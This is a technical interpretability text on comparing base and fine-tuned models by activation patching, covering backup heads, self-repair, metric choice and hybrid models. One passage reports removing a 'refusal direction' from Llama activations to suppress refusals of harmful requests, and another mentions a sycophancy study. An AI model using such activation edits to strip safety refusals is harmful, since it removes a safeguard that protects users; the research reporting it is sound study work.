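Denoising does not find B, even though A is inactive in the base model. The experimenter saved B's activation during a normal run of the fine-tuned model, when A was active and B was inactive, so inserting that activation into the base model changes nothing.

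A has the scores of a member of an OR, with an interaction of −0.8. If A and B were always-active heads, A's noising score would be 1 minus B's denoising score, so A should have a partner with D = 0.8, but no component has that score. The rule fails because it assumes that no changed component feeds into another, and here B's output depends on A's.

A lone OR member can also result from nesting. In the earlier case, (A AND B) OR C, head C has a high D and a low N, while A and B, which together can replace it, each score 0 in both directions. Comparing activations distinguishes this case from a quiet backup, because the activations of A and B already differ between the two intact models, whereas a quiet backup's activation changes only after the experimenter removes the main head.

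### Sweeping again, or copying the backup's weights

One way to find B is to keep A's base activation patched into the fine-tuned model and repeat the noising sweep. The behaviour now starts at 0.8, and also patching in B's base activation reduces it to 0. B's effect is now 0.8, up from 0 in the first sweep, while an irrelevant head's effect is still 0. Only components in layers after A can respond to its absence, so the second sweep can skip the earlier layers.

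The experimenter can also copy B's weights into the base model. A is inactive there, so B produces 0.8 of the behaviour. When the experimenter patches weights, A and B are an ordinary OR-like pair (D = 1 and N = 0.2 for A, D = 0.8 and N = 0 for B), and the rule that failed for activations holds. This method works even if nobody has found A yet.

A variant with activations is to remove A from the fine-tuned model, save B's resulting activation, and insert it into the base model. This also gives 0.8.

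The second sweep and the weight patch can give different results. Suppose fine-tuning left both heads as they were and changed only an earlier MLP layer, which now attaches "Ines" to "Halvern". In the base model, the heads already copied names, and B acted whenever A failed. Removing A from the fine-tuned model still activates B, so the second sweep finds it. But copying B's weights does nothing, because they are the same in both models. In this case the backup came from pretraining, and fine-tuning only gave it a new name to copy.

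### Backup name movers in GPT-2 small

The best-known backup components are in GPT-2 small's circuit for the name task about John and Mary. Kevin Wang and colleagues mapped this circuit in 2022 and found three name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the output, and eight backup heads, which do more of this copying when an experimenter removes the name movers.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the backups compensate when name movers are removed. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference between the right and the wrong name by only 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers removed the name movers but held the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. The backups contributed more with each name mover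 removed.

Unlike head B, these heads contribute something (0.57) in the intact model, so a sensitive enough sweep could give them a small score even with the name movers in place.

To find backups without knowing them in advance, Gong and colleagues rank each remaining head by how much its effect grows:

growth = effect of removing the head after the name movers − effect of removing it from the intact model

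The subtraction matters because some heads are important in both conditions, and those aren't backups. This ranking placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking that used only the intact model, 77% for the best that used only the damaged model, and 50% for random order. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads whose loss hurt performance on the task by a similar amount, the 94% fell to about 40%. The method therefore finds backups for the particular heads removed, not just heads that become important in any damaged model.

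They also prove that a fully quiet backup and an irrelevant component can have identical activations, gradients and single-removal effects in the intact model. No ranking based on these measurements can separate the two, so B's zeros in the Halvern table don't show whether B is a backup or irrelevant.

Outside this circuit, the evidence for the ranking is much weaker. The ranking agreed with separately measured repair in eleven of twelve tests covering four groups of mechanisms, but the average rank agreement was only 0.12, where 1 is perfect. For fine-tuned models, one would replace "removing" with "patching from the base model" in both terms of the formula. The ranking would then need a first set of components to remove, which an ordinary denoising sweep can supply.

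### Where the figure of 70% comes from

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates, but point out that the replacement is incomplete. If a component adds X to a logit and the backup restores 0.7X, removing the component still lowers the logit by 0.3X, which is usually large enough to notice. When patching between two models, if the backup restores 70% of the gap, a component that would have had N = 1 has N = 0.3, and N reaches 0 only if the replacement is complete.

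Their 0.7 comes from McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, and the original result is narrower. The researchers used a 7-billion-parameter model and 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of a whole layer with its output on other prompts, then measured how the later layers' direct contributions to the predicted token changed. The 70% is an approximate figure for middle layers, and it combines two responses:

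- A later attention layer contributes more to the predicted token. This is the Hydra effect, named after the monster that grew new heads.
- Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's top prediction, lower it less.

In layer 23 of 32, where the compensation was most predictable, almost all of it came from the MLP layers. So 70% is not a typical rate for a backup head that replaces another head, and an experimenter can't use it to correct a low N.

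Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup components come from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so rewards spare capacity. McGrath and colleagues tested this with the 7-billion-parameter model, which was trained without dropout, and found that it still compensated for removed components. They conjecture that training itself might sometimes break components, which would make backups useful.

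### Compensation without any backup

Removing a single head gives less regular results. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed heads one at a time from several models, using ordinary text instead of a chosen task. They define self-repair as the part of a head's direct effect that remains in the output after the head is removed. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

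Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes there was almost none, and sometimes the correct token's logit rose after the head was removed. Self-repair therefore doesn't restore a fixed share, such as 70%, of every late head's effect.

Some heads showed self-repair even in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where no later head or MLP can respond. The cause is the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to its length before the model computes the logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number S′, and everything that remains in the stream counts for more:

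change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

For example, suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the removed head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31, rather than −0.5. More than a third of the head's effect seems to have been restored, although no component has acted differently. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation might account for about 30% of self-repair.

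The share depends on the replacement. On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect, setting the head to zero reduced S every time, while inserting its output from unrelated text reduced S on about 91% of them. Patching from the base model probably matters less, because the base model's version of the head often has an output of similar size. An experimenter can check whether normalisation is the source of a backup by holding the normalisation factor at its original value. When Gong and colleagues did this in the name task, their ranking improved from 94% to 98%, so normalisation wasn't the source of the backups they had found.

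### Backups that were pushing the other way

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that many backup components are active all along and oppose the main component, although the name "backup" suggests that they switch on when something fails. Removing the main component weakens this opposition, which looks like repair.

The researchers tested four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on judging whether short factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the judgment. The researchers moved those neurons in steps from their normal value to their value on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and measured what later parts of the network contributed at each step. Most of these contributions followed a roughly straight line, whereas a switch would stay flat up to some point and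 then rise. Of the 81 later parts tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those moved in the opposite direction to the main neurons.

The clearest examples switched from opposing an answer to supporting it, but sometimes only at unrealistic values. The strongest one in Qwen still opposed the right answer when the main neurons were fully at their values for the opposite answer, and began to support it only when the researchers pushed those neurons further than any normal input would.

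Ahmad and colleagues present this as the only explanation of self-repair, which seems too strong because they studied one task and selected the later parts for having weights that promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong". Their account does explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found, since replacing a component with its output from random text changes it by a different amount each time. Cross-model patching has the same problem, because the difference between the two models' activations varies from prompt to prompt.

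An opposing component also gives different patching scores from an inactive one. Suppose that in the fine-tuned Halvern model, A contributes 1.3 and B contributes −0.3, but B contributes +0.5 when A is removed. B's base version again contributes nothing.

| Head | D | N |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| B | −0.3 | −0.3 |

B now has a negative score in both sweeps, so it appears to be a head that hurts the behaviour. An experimenter who keeps only positive scores would discard the one component that explains A's low N.

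Patching A with a halfway mix of its two activations can show whether a real backup responds in proportion to how much of A is missing or switches on only when A is almost absent. The original quiet backup restores 0.8 of the behaviour when A is gone. If it responds in proportion, the halfway patch leaves 0.5 from A plus 0.4 from the backup, or 0.9 of the behaviour. If it switches on only when A is almost absent, the same patch leaves 0.5. Full patches give the same scores in both cases.

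### When the two models compensate differently

The one-model results don't transfer directly to a comparison of two models. Suppose fine-tuning changed only head A's weights. Patching A's base activation into the fine-tuned model at every position reproduces the base model exactly, so N = 1 however strongly the later heads respond, because they respond the same way in the base model, where A is also inactive. Compensation can therefore lower N only if fine-tuning changed something else, either the backup itself or the information it reads.

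The same reasoning applies to opposing components. Suppose A adds 1 point and a later MLP layer cancels 30% of A's contribution in both models. The gap between the models is 0.7, and each patch of A moves the behaviour by 0.7, so D = N = 1. Now suppose fine-tuning also strengthened the MLP layer, so that it cancels 50%. The fine-tuned model reaches only 0.5, but patching A's fine-tuned activation into the base model produces 0.7, because the base model's MLP layer cancels less. D is 1.4 and N is still 1. The interaction is negative although neither model contains a second path to the answer.

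Ahmad and colleagues offer some evidence on whether fine-tuning alters compensation in this way. They repeated their experiment on the base versions of the four models, using only statements that both versions judged correctly, and found the same compensating components in both. For three families, they also report how much of the lost judgment these components restored:

| Family | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
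|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9B | 11–13% | 6–9% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 22–27% | 9–10% |
| Mistral, 7B | 24–25% | 8–11% |

The share is smaller after instruction tuning because tuning strengthened the judgment far more than it did the compensating components. In Qwen, the judgment became about three times as strong, while the response of the strongest compensating neuron grew by only a fifth. In Llama, two of the four featured components clearly opposed the right answer only after tuning, so tuning can also strengthen the opposition.

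These experiments replaced each model's activations with its own activations from another statement, not with activations from the other model. The base models could also already tell true statements from false ones. The results therefore suggest that instruction-tuned models mostly inherit compensation for an ability the base model already had, but they don't show whether training on a new fact creates a backup for it.

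The two arithmetic-trained models studied by Prakash and colleagues would be good candidates for finding backup heads, because their circuits kept some accuracy without the Value Fetchers. That accuracy could come from heads that were already contributing or from heads that became active only after the removal. Recording the other heads' activations before and after the removal would distinguish between these explanations.

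## Other reasons why the two directions disagree

Gates, chains and backups make D and N differ because the changed components depend on one another. The two scores can also differ when every component contributes independently, and interactions between components don't always make them differ. Either case may arise from the measure, the mix of prompts, or the fact that every patched model is a hybrid that was never trained as a whole.

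### Additive changes that look like gates

Suppose that two heads in the fine-tuned Halvern model each add 2 points to the logit difference between "Ines" and "Peter", whatever the other head does. On one prompt the base model's logit difference is −1, and on another it is −3:

| Base model | With one head | With both heads | D and N for accuracy | D and N for the logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
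| −1 | +1 | +3 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| −3 | −1 | +1 | 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Measured by accuracy, the difference between the models looks OR-like on the first prompt, where either head is enough for the right answer, and AND-like on the second, where the model needs both. The heads do the same thing on both prompts, but the base model starts at a different distance from zero. On a third prompt where the base model starts at −5, even the fine-tuned model would be wrong, and accuracy would show no difference between the models.

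Probabilities cause a milder version of the problem. These are the scores for the second prompt, assuming that the model chooses only between the two names:

| Measure | D | N | Apparent pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0 | 1 | AND-like |
| Probability of "Ines" | 0.32 | 0.68 | AND-like |
| Logarithm of that probability | 0.63 | 0.37 | OR-like |
| Logit difference | 0.5 | 0.5 | Additive |

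When the probability is low, each extra logit point raises it by more than the last, so the second head seems to have a larger effect than the first. Log-probability rises by less with each extra point, levelling off as the probability approaches 1, so the second head always seems to have a smaller effect on it. Any two additive heads therefore look partly OR-like with this metric, which would matter for a two-way version of the unlearning score that Lee and colleagues based on log-probability.

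The choice of measure was already a problem for patching within a single model, where studies used different ones. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared probability, the logit difference and a measure of how much the model's whole prediction differs from the clean run's. They recommended the logit difference, partly because probability can miss components that make the right answer less likely.

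An experimenter can check for this by recording both accuracy and the logit difference in the same patched runs. If D and N differ for accuracy but agree for the logit difference, the apparent gate comes from the threshold used to score accuracy, so the accuracy result isn't evidence about how the heads combine. That result is still correct, and it's the one that matters for judging whether a repaired model will answer safely.

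### Averages over unlike prompts

As with the film facts, an average over prompts can hide opposite interactions. Here are three invented pairs of heads, each with the same scores for both heads unless the table states otherwise:

| How the heads work | D and N for head A on half of the prompts | On the other half | Mean D and N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive everywhere | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
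| OR-like on some prompts, AND-like on others | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| A does all the work on some prompts, B on others | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The average noising and denoising effects are the same whether two heads each contribute part of the behavior on every prompt, each produce all of it on different prompts, or can substitute for each other on half of the prompts and are both required on the rest. A clearly non-zero mean of N − D shows that the components interact on at least some prompts, but a mean of zero doesn't rule out interaction.

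The remedy is to run both patches on the same prompts and plot D against N, with one point per prompt. The first pair in the table would produce one cluster. Each of the other pairs would produce two, and the positions of the clusters would differ from pair to pair.

The logit difference is the best metric for this plot. With accuracy, the two Halvern prompts above would land exactly where the middle row predicts, even though the heads are additive on both. When answers are sampled text rather than logits, each prompt also needs many answers, because a single answer can only count as 0 or 1.

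### Hybrids that behave like neither model

The recipient's later layers were never trained with the donor's state, so a patched model's behavior can fall outside the range of the two original models. Laubrock found several cases of this.

In that study, a model reads a German text and has to answer whether a human ("Mensch") or an AI ("KI") wrote it. The score for each text is the log-probability of "KI" minus that of "Mensch", averaged over both orders of the two options. Laubrock then calculates the model's sensitivity:

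d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human text, and z converts this chance into units of the normal distribution. A d′ of 0 means the model does no better than guessing, and a negative d′ means it tends to score human texts as more AI-like. A patch that pushes every text equally towards "KI" leaves d′ unchanged, so d′ measures how well the model tells texts apart, regardless of any general bias.

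The patching experiments used two models with 32 layers each, Apertus 1.5 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They compared the base version with the version after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example dialogues. On 238 summaries of textbook chapters, half by humans and half by an AI, SFT made both models worse. Copying the residual stream at layer 16 gave these values of d′:

| Positions copied | Apertus, SFT into base | Apertus, base into SFT | OLMo 2, SFT into base | OLMo 2, base into SFT |
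|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | −0.04 | −0.12 | −0.50 |
| The text | 0.43 | −0.11 | Little change | Little change |
| The question and answer cue after it | −0.42 | 0.41 | −0.61 | 0.04 |

At this depth, the states of the text transferred none of the difference in either direction, while the states after the text transferred all of the difference or more. A sweep over 12 layers gave the same result from layer 14 upwards. In the lower layers, the text states transferred part of the difference in Apertus, about 22–46% from SFT into base and 30–64% from base into SFT, but they had no effect at any layer in OLMo 2.

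Some patches overshot by a wide margin. At layer 12, the Apertus base model fell from 0.43 to −0.48 when it received the SFT model's states after the text. This shift of 0.91 is almost twice the gap of 0.47 between the two checkpoints. If we treat the loss of sensitivity as the behaviour that fine-tuning added, D is about 1.9, while N at the same layer is at most about 0.74.

Redundancy can't explain why the base model ends up far below both originals, even though a D so far above N would normally suggest it. Given the same states, the SFT model's upper layers produce guesses and the base model's produce a reversed ranking, so the two sets of layers must process those states differently. Fine-tuning may have adapted the SFT model's upper layers to the new states, or the base model's layers may respond badly to states that didn't occur in their training. The two scores can't distinguish between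 these explanations.

Damage can also look like a perfect transfer. The Apertus SFT model performs close to chance on the summaries, so any patch that ruins the base model's ability to judge them will lower it to the SFT model's level. Copying only the last position lowered the base model by about the whole gap but didn't raise the SFT model. This gives a D of about 1 and an N of about 0, which is the pattern expected from an OR-like mechanism, but damage could also produce it.

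Laubrock also swapped whole blocks of layers. Converting the results for the first eight layers of Apertus into D and N shows how much they depend on the kind of text:

| Texts | D | N | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook summaries | 1.98 | 1.34 | −0.64 |
| Short chat messages | 0.16 | 0.92 | +0.76 |
| Mean of the two | 1.07 | 1.13 | +0.06 |

The mean looks like a tidy additive change located entirely in these layers, which is true of neither kind of text.

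### Checking a hybrid for damage

To test whether swapping layers disturbs the models in general, Laubrock repeated the swaps on a judgement that SFT had hardly changed, namely whether statements about diverse facts are true. None of the 14 Apertus hybrids and only one of the 14 OLMo 2 hybrids fell reliably outside the range of the original models. More of them did so when judging the summaries: six of the 18 built from Apertus and four of the 18 built from OLMo 2.

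This is good evidence that the swaps don't damage everything, but the control is easier than the real test. Both models judged the facts well, with d′ between about 1.4 and 1.8. On the summaries they were near chance, so a slight disturbance can change the order of the texts. Laubrock points out that the right control would be a near-chance judgement that SFT had left unchanged, but did not run one.

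A hybrid can write fluently and still have partly stopped answering the question. All the hybrids predicted ordinary text about as well as expected, but one of them, with eight SFT layers below the base model's remaining layers, put only 39% of its probability on the two permitted answers, compared with 68% for the base model and 83% for the SFT model.

A more direct check would be to add random vectors at the same positions, each the same length as the difference between the two models' states, and measure d′ again. The medical-advice experiment used a random direction in a similar way. If random vectors also push the Apertus base model down to about 0, a fall to 0 is no evidence of transfer. If they never push it to −0.48, the reversed ranking must come from something specific in the SFT model's states.

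It also helps to copy all positions at the same layer, because even that may not reproduce the donor. From layer 24 upwards, copying the base model's entire stream into the Apertus SFT model raised d′ only to 0.24–0.37, short of the base model's 0.43, because the SFT model's last steps were still in place. A single group of positions is unlikely to do better at those layers.

### A recipient already at the maximum

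Laubrock's second task shows how a ceiling can affect just one direction. The models judged negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", and post-training made several of the models much better at this task.

In Gemma 3 4B, copying the post-trained model's states for the statement itself into the base model closed at most 19% of the gap. The reverse copy lowered the post-trained model's score from 3.42 to 0.09, almost to the base model's level. This looks strongly AND-like, but the base model put only 19% of its probability on the two permitted answers.

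In Apertus, the same kind of patch closed at most 23% of the gap, but the reverse copy had no visible effect at any layer. The SFT model may still need its new representation of the statement, because d′ can miss some of the damage a patch does. The SFT model had ordered all or nearly all of the 100 pairs of true and false statements correctly, which gives the maximum d′ of 3.64. A patch could have halved the difference in log-probability between every true statement and its false partner without changing d′. Measuring the average difference would reveal such a loss.

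### Changed coordinates

A mismatch in coordinates, which makes a D of 0 uninformative, can affect only one of the two patching directions. Suppose fine-tuning moved "Ines" to a new direction of the residual stream and adapted the later layers to it, but those layers still respond to the old directions too. Then inserting the new activation into the base model has no effect (D = 0), while inserting the old activation into the fine-tuned model brings back "Peter" (N = 1).

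These scores fit an AND-like difference, and in a sense the difference is AND-like, because the head and the later layers both had to change. But the base model is not missing a second piece of knowledge about Halvern, so an experimenter who looked for one would not find one.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, report this kind of one-way compatibility in Llama and Mistral models. They paired true statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" with false ones such as "The city of Seattle is in France". They then copied a hidden state from one model's run on the true statement into the other model's run on the false one, and checked whether the answer moved towards "TRUE". Copying from the base model into the post-trained model nearly always worked, but copying in the opposite direction often failed.

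The base models could generally judge these facts by themselves, so missing knowledge is unlikely to explain the failures. A similar experiment is a useful control for cross-model patching. Before interpreting a low D, one can copy activations for a task that both models can already do. If that fails at the same layer and position, a low D for the new behaviour is weak evidence of an AND.

Compatibility also depends on what one copies. For refusal, Du and colleagues took the average difference between a model's states on harmful and harmless requests, then removed this direction to suppress refusals or added it to cause them. Here is what happened in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

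| Direction taken from | Refusals of harmful requests after removing it | Refusals of harmless requests after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| None (unchanged model) | 98% | 0% |
| The Instruct model itself | 1% | 100% |
| A version with SFT only | 36% | 98% |
| The base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction hardly works in the Instruct model, but its truthfulness direction works there about as well as the Instruct model's own. Fine-tuning therefore didn't rotate the whole space, and a successful test on one feature doesn't guarantee that another will transfer.

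In one exception, the base model's refusal direction made the SFT-only version refuse 85% of harmless requests. Du and colleagues also cite earlier work in which refusal directions from post-trained models worked in base models. Refusal thus seems to transfer better from the post-trained model into the base model, whereas the knowledge states in their study transferred better the other way. The base model's direction may also be a poor measure of refusal, because the base model refused only 21% of the harmful requests.

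Laubrock's data suggest that token position matters as well. A linear classifier of authorship was trained on a base model's states and tested on those of its post-trained version, or the reverse. It lost at most 0.15 d′ on average at the positions of the text, but 0.7 to 1.9 d′ at the last position in the upper third of the network. Patches near the answer often have the largest effects, but the base model's layers are also least likely to process the donor's states correctly there.

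One way to test for changed coordinates is to fit a rotation between the two models' states, as Zhou did, and apply it to the donor's activation before inserting it. If D rises, the changed coordinates were at least part of the cause. The prompts used for fitting should be unrelated to the behaviour, because otherwise a map more flexible than a rotation could learn to supply the new answer itself.

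The refusal experiment also shows why somebody should read the patched model's answers. Du and colleagues count an answer as a refusal if it begins with a phrase such as "I can't" or "I am sorry". This rule makes it easy to score hundreds of answers, but a patched model that produces gibberish would count as having stopped refusing, and N for refusal would be 1.

### Components that oppose the behaviour

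A changed component that pushes against the behaviour by a fixed amount gets the same negative score in both directions if the metric is the logit difference, but the two directions can disagree if the metric is probability.

Suppose the logit difference for "Ines" is −5 in the base model and +1 in the fine-tuned model, and that one changed head lowers it by 1 in either model:

| Measure | D | N |
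|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| Probability of "Ines" | −0.01 | −0.21 |

The base model gives "Ines" a probability below 1%, so the head can barely lower it further. The head's effect is visible only with noising, which raises the fine-tuned model's probability of "Ines" from 73% to 88%.

Zhang and Nanda saw something similar in GPT-2 small, where two known heads work against the correct name in the task about John and Mary. When they denoised one head at a time and used an ordinary sentence as the corrupted prompt, the logit difference identified both of these heads and probability only one. (With random noise in the corrupted prompt, both measures found both heads.)

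Even the sign of an effect can depend on the recipient. Laubrock also tried a prompt with the question before the text. With this prompt, SFT lowered Apertus's d′ from 0.36 to −0.19. Patching the SFT model's states for the question into the base model raised its d′ to 0.55, as if those states opposed the change. Patching the base model's states for the question into the SFT model raised its d′ to 0.10, as if the SFT model's own states there had been causing the loss. D is −0.35 and N is 0.53, so any description of these states as helping or opposing the change has to name the recipient.

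Opposing components also affect patches of whole groups. If head A contributes 1.4 of the behaviour and head B contributes −0.4, copying A alone produces more of the behaviour than copying both. The behaviour may therefore rise and fall as the group grows. Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) found roughly this pattern in *Beyond Learning* when they copied weights from a stronger model into a weaker one. They ranked the attention and MLP weight matrices by how much the size of their outputs differed between the two models, and copied the top 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128.

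Gemma-2-2B solved 6% of a set of maths problems and its instruction-tuned version solved 30%, when each could write up to 512 tokens. Copying 64 matrices from the tuned model into the base model raised the base model's accuracy to 14%, but copying 128 gave a worse result. Accuracy would have to rise again as more weights were copied, because copying every changed weight would turn the base model into the tuned one.

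The additional matrices may oppose the behaviour, or they may work only together with others that were still missing. Yoon and colleagues think the copied parts probably interact with the rest of the model, but they don't test this against the alternatives. Copying the second 64 matrices without the first 64 would help distinguish these explanations. If the second 64 lower the logit difference for the correct answers by the same amount on their own, they oppose the behaviour independently. If they do so only in combination with the first 64, the two sets interact. Copying random sets of the same size, with the same mix of attention and MLP matrices, would show how much harm comes from copying any set of that size.

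Chance is a third explanation, because the test had only 50 questions. In the study's most striking result, copying 16 matrices from Phi-3.5-mini into Phi-3-mini closed 300% of the gap between them. Phi-3-mini went from 3 correct answers to 6, while Phi-3.5-mini had 4, so the gap was only one question. Yoon and colleagues also chose the best of five group sizes using the same questions. The models had only 32 tokens for each solution, so the patched model may have gained points by stating its final answer sooner rather than by doing better maths. Reading its six correct answers would probably show whether it did.

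## Reading the two sets of results and choosing the next test

A component's D and N scores together narrow down how it contributes. In this table, "high" means clearly above the scores of randomly chosen components, because no fixed cut-off suits every model and measure.

| Scores | What they support | What they don't show | Explanations that remain | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D and N both high | The fine-tuned activation is enough in the base model, and the fine-tuned model fails without it | That fine-tuning changed this component's own weights | Its own change, or earlier changes that pass through it | Copy its weights instead of its activation |
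| D high, N low | The activation is enough in the base model, but the fine-tuned model can do without it | That the fine-tuned model doesn't use it | Another active path, a quiet backup, or damage to the base model that looks like transfer | Keep it removed from the fine-tuned model and repeat the noising sweep |
| D low, N high | The fine-tuned model depends on it, but it isn't enough in the base model | That it produces the behaviour by itself | Other necessary changes, mismatched coordinates, or damage to the fine-tuned model | Keep it inserted in the base model and repeat the denoising sweep |
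| D and N both low | A single patch has little effect on either original model | That the component is irrelevant | No role in the change, a nested difference, a quiet backup, or opposite effects on different prompts | Patch groups, and repeat both sweeps with another component already patched |

It's worth rescoring the existing runs with the logit difference before running any of these tests, because a threshold in the measure can produce either unequal pattern by itself.

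Most components in a large model will score low on both noising and denoising. Nearly all of them probably have nothing to do with the change, but the scores can't distinguish these irrelevant components from the members of a nested difference.

### Patching two components at once

A joint patch tests whether two components can replace each other or need each other. The experimenter inserts both into the base model and compares the result with the sum of their D scores, then removes both from the fine-tuned model and compares the loss with the sum of their N scores. For the graded pairs from the earlier examples, this gives:

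| Difference | Both inserted | Sum of single insertions | Both removed | Sum of single removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR-like | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| AND-like | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Additive | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

When two components are interchangeable, inserting both has a smaller effect than the sum of the effects of inserting each alone, but removing both has a larger effect than the sum for removing each alone. Gong and colleagues found this removal pattern in GPT-2 small, where removing the three name movers and their eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each one alone.

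This reversal is easy to overlook. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), removes attention heads jointly to sort them into a cooperative cluster and a group of substitutes. Removing six high-priority heads together gave a ratio of only 0.17–0.24, which the study attributes to the heads compensating for each other. If the ratio is the joint effect divided by the sum of the single effects, an AND-like explanation, in which the behaviour needs all six heads, fits better. Each single removal would then destroy the behaviour, so removing all six would do one-sixth (0.17) of the summed damage. Six perfect substitutes would give a ratio far above 1. A measure that levels off could also produce a low ratio.

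### From single scores to a structure

Suppose that fine-tuning on the Halvern documents changed the activations of four attention heads, W, X, Y and Z, and that none of them feeds into another. The two sweeps give these invented scores:

| Head | D | N |
|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 0 |
| X | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 0.7 | 0 |
| Z | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Y looks replaceable and Z looks additive. Their D scores add up to 1, so an experimenter could easily stop here and report that these two heads carry the change. Five further steps show what that report would miss:

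1. Draw a cumulative insertion curve. Insert the head with the highest D into the base model, then add the next one, and so on. Y gives 0.7, and Y with Z gives 1.0, so the curve reaches the top after two heads.
2. Draw a cumulative removal curve by giving the same heads their base activations in the fine-tuned model. The behaviour stays at 1.0 without Y and falls only to 0.7 without Y and Z. Something else must therefore supply the remaining 0.7.
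3. Keep Y removed and repeat the noising sweep. Removing W now lowers the behaviour from 1.0 to 0.3, and so does removing X. Removing Z lowers it to 0.7, the same loss as before.
4. Insert W and X together into the base model. They give 0.7, although each gives 0 alone.
5. Patch the complement, which means every component except the four heads. Giving all of these their base activations in the fine-tuned model should leave the behaviour at 1.0. Inserting their fine-tuned activations into the base model should leave it at 0.

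These runs show that the behaviour gains 0.7 if Y is present or if W and X are both present, and another 0.3 if Z is present. Four heads have 16 possible combinations, and the runs cover 14 of them. The other two, Y with W and Y with X, should each give 0.7.

The result of removing Y and Z in the second step can also be checked against the result of inserting W and X in the fourth. In both runs, W and X have their fine-tuned activations and Y and Z have their base ones, so the results should match. If they don't, changes outside the four heads matter, or one head feeds another after all.

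For the complement test, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend a wide range of prompts that vary everything the proposed circuit is supposed to handle. They also explain why restoring a behaviour isn't enough to confirm a whole circuit. Denoising can succeed by restoring a cross-section of the circuit, so it can miss parts before or after that cross-section. In their "Nobel Peace Prize" example, restoring the connections from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron is enough, because the head then sends the neuron the right signal. But when the experimenter corrupts everything else, the connection from the head to the neuron must also stay intact.

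The complement test can also miss a head. A fifth head could work together with W as another path to the answer. The four heads would still be enough, and everything outside them would still have no effect alone, so both halves of the test would give the expected results.

If the difference were (W AND X) OR (Y AND Z), all eight single scores would be 0, so we couldn't use them to choose which head to hold fixed for a second sweep. Holding each head fixed in turn would amount to testing every pair.

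### What the tests cost

The medical-advice experiment divided its model into 1,008 components. For a model of that size, the number of patched runs per prompt would be:

| Test | Patched runs | Time at one run per second |
|---|---|---|
| Every component, both directions | 2,016 | 34 minutes |
| A second sweep with one component removed | 1,007 | 17 minutes |
| Every pair, one direction | 507,528 | 5.9 days |
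| Every group of three, one direction | 170,191,056 | 5.4 years |

A second sweep takes little compute because the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of candidates. Gong and colleagues prove that when the experimenter removes a set of components and then tests a candidate, the change in the candidate's effect includes all its interactions with that set, even those that involve three or more components. Testing the candidate against each removed component separately takes more runs and misses those larger interactions.

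When the first sweeps don't show where to start, the experimenter can patch large blocks, such as several layers at once, and then divide any block that has an effect. Suppose a block with a high D contains both W and X, and dividing it puts them in different halves. If neither half has any effect alone, the split has probably separated two changes that have an effect only together. The experimenter can then keep one half patched while dividing the other. This usually takes far fewer runs than testing all pairs, but a large block may contain opposing components that hide the effect.

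### Greedy searches

A greedy search needs fewer runs, but as with (A AND B) OR C, greedy noising drops one of the interchangeable paths, and which one depends on the search order. In the four-head example, it keeps only Y and Z if it starts with W, but keeps W, X and Z if it starts with Y.

Chen and colleagues show that greedy denoising has the opposite problem. If two heads are both necessary, inserting the first into the base model doesn't change the behaviour, so the search marks that head as irrelevant but leaves it inserted. Inserting the second then restores the behaviour, and the search attributes the whole effect to the second head.

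Running the search in several random orders helps because a head that appears in only some of the results probably has a replacement if the search used noising, or a necessary partner if it used denoising.

### Averaging over all the orders

Shapley values, from the theory of cooperative games, remove the dependence on order by averaging over it. The experimenter inserts the components one at a time in every possible order and averages what each one adds when it arrives:

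Shapley value of i = average over all orders of [f(components before i, plus i) − f(components before i)]

*Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses this method inside single attention heads. The players are a head's queries, keys and values, which determine where the head attends and what it copies. Each can come from either of two prompts. The three shares always add up to the head's total effect, unlike D or N scores.

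For two components, the Shapley value is exactly the average of D and N, so it can't tell an OR from an AND. With more components it also includes the intermediate combinations, so in the four-head example it gives some credit to W and X:

| Head | Shapley value | Smallest gain | Gain alone (D) | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
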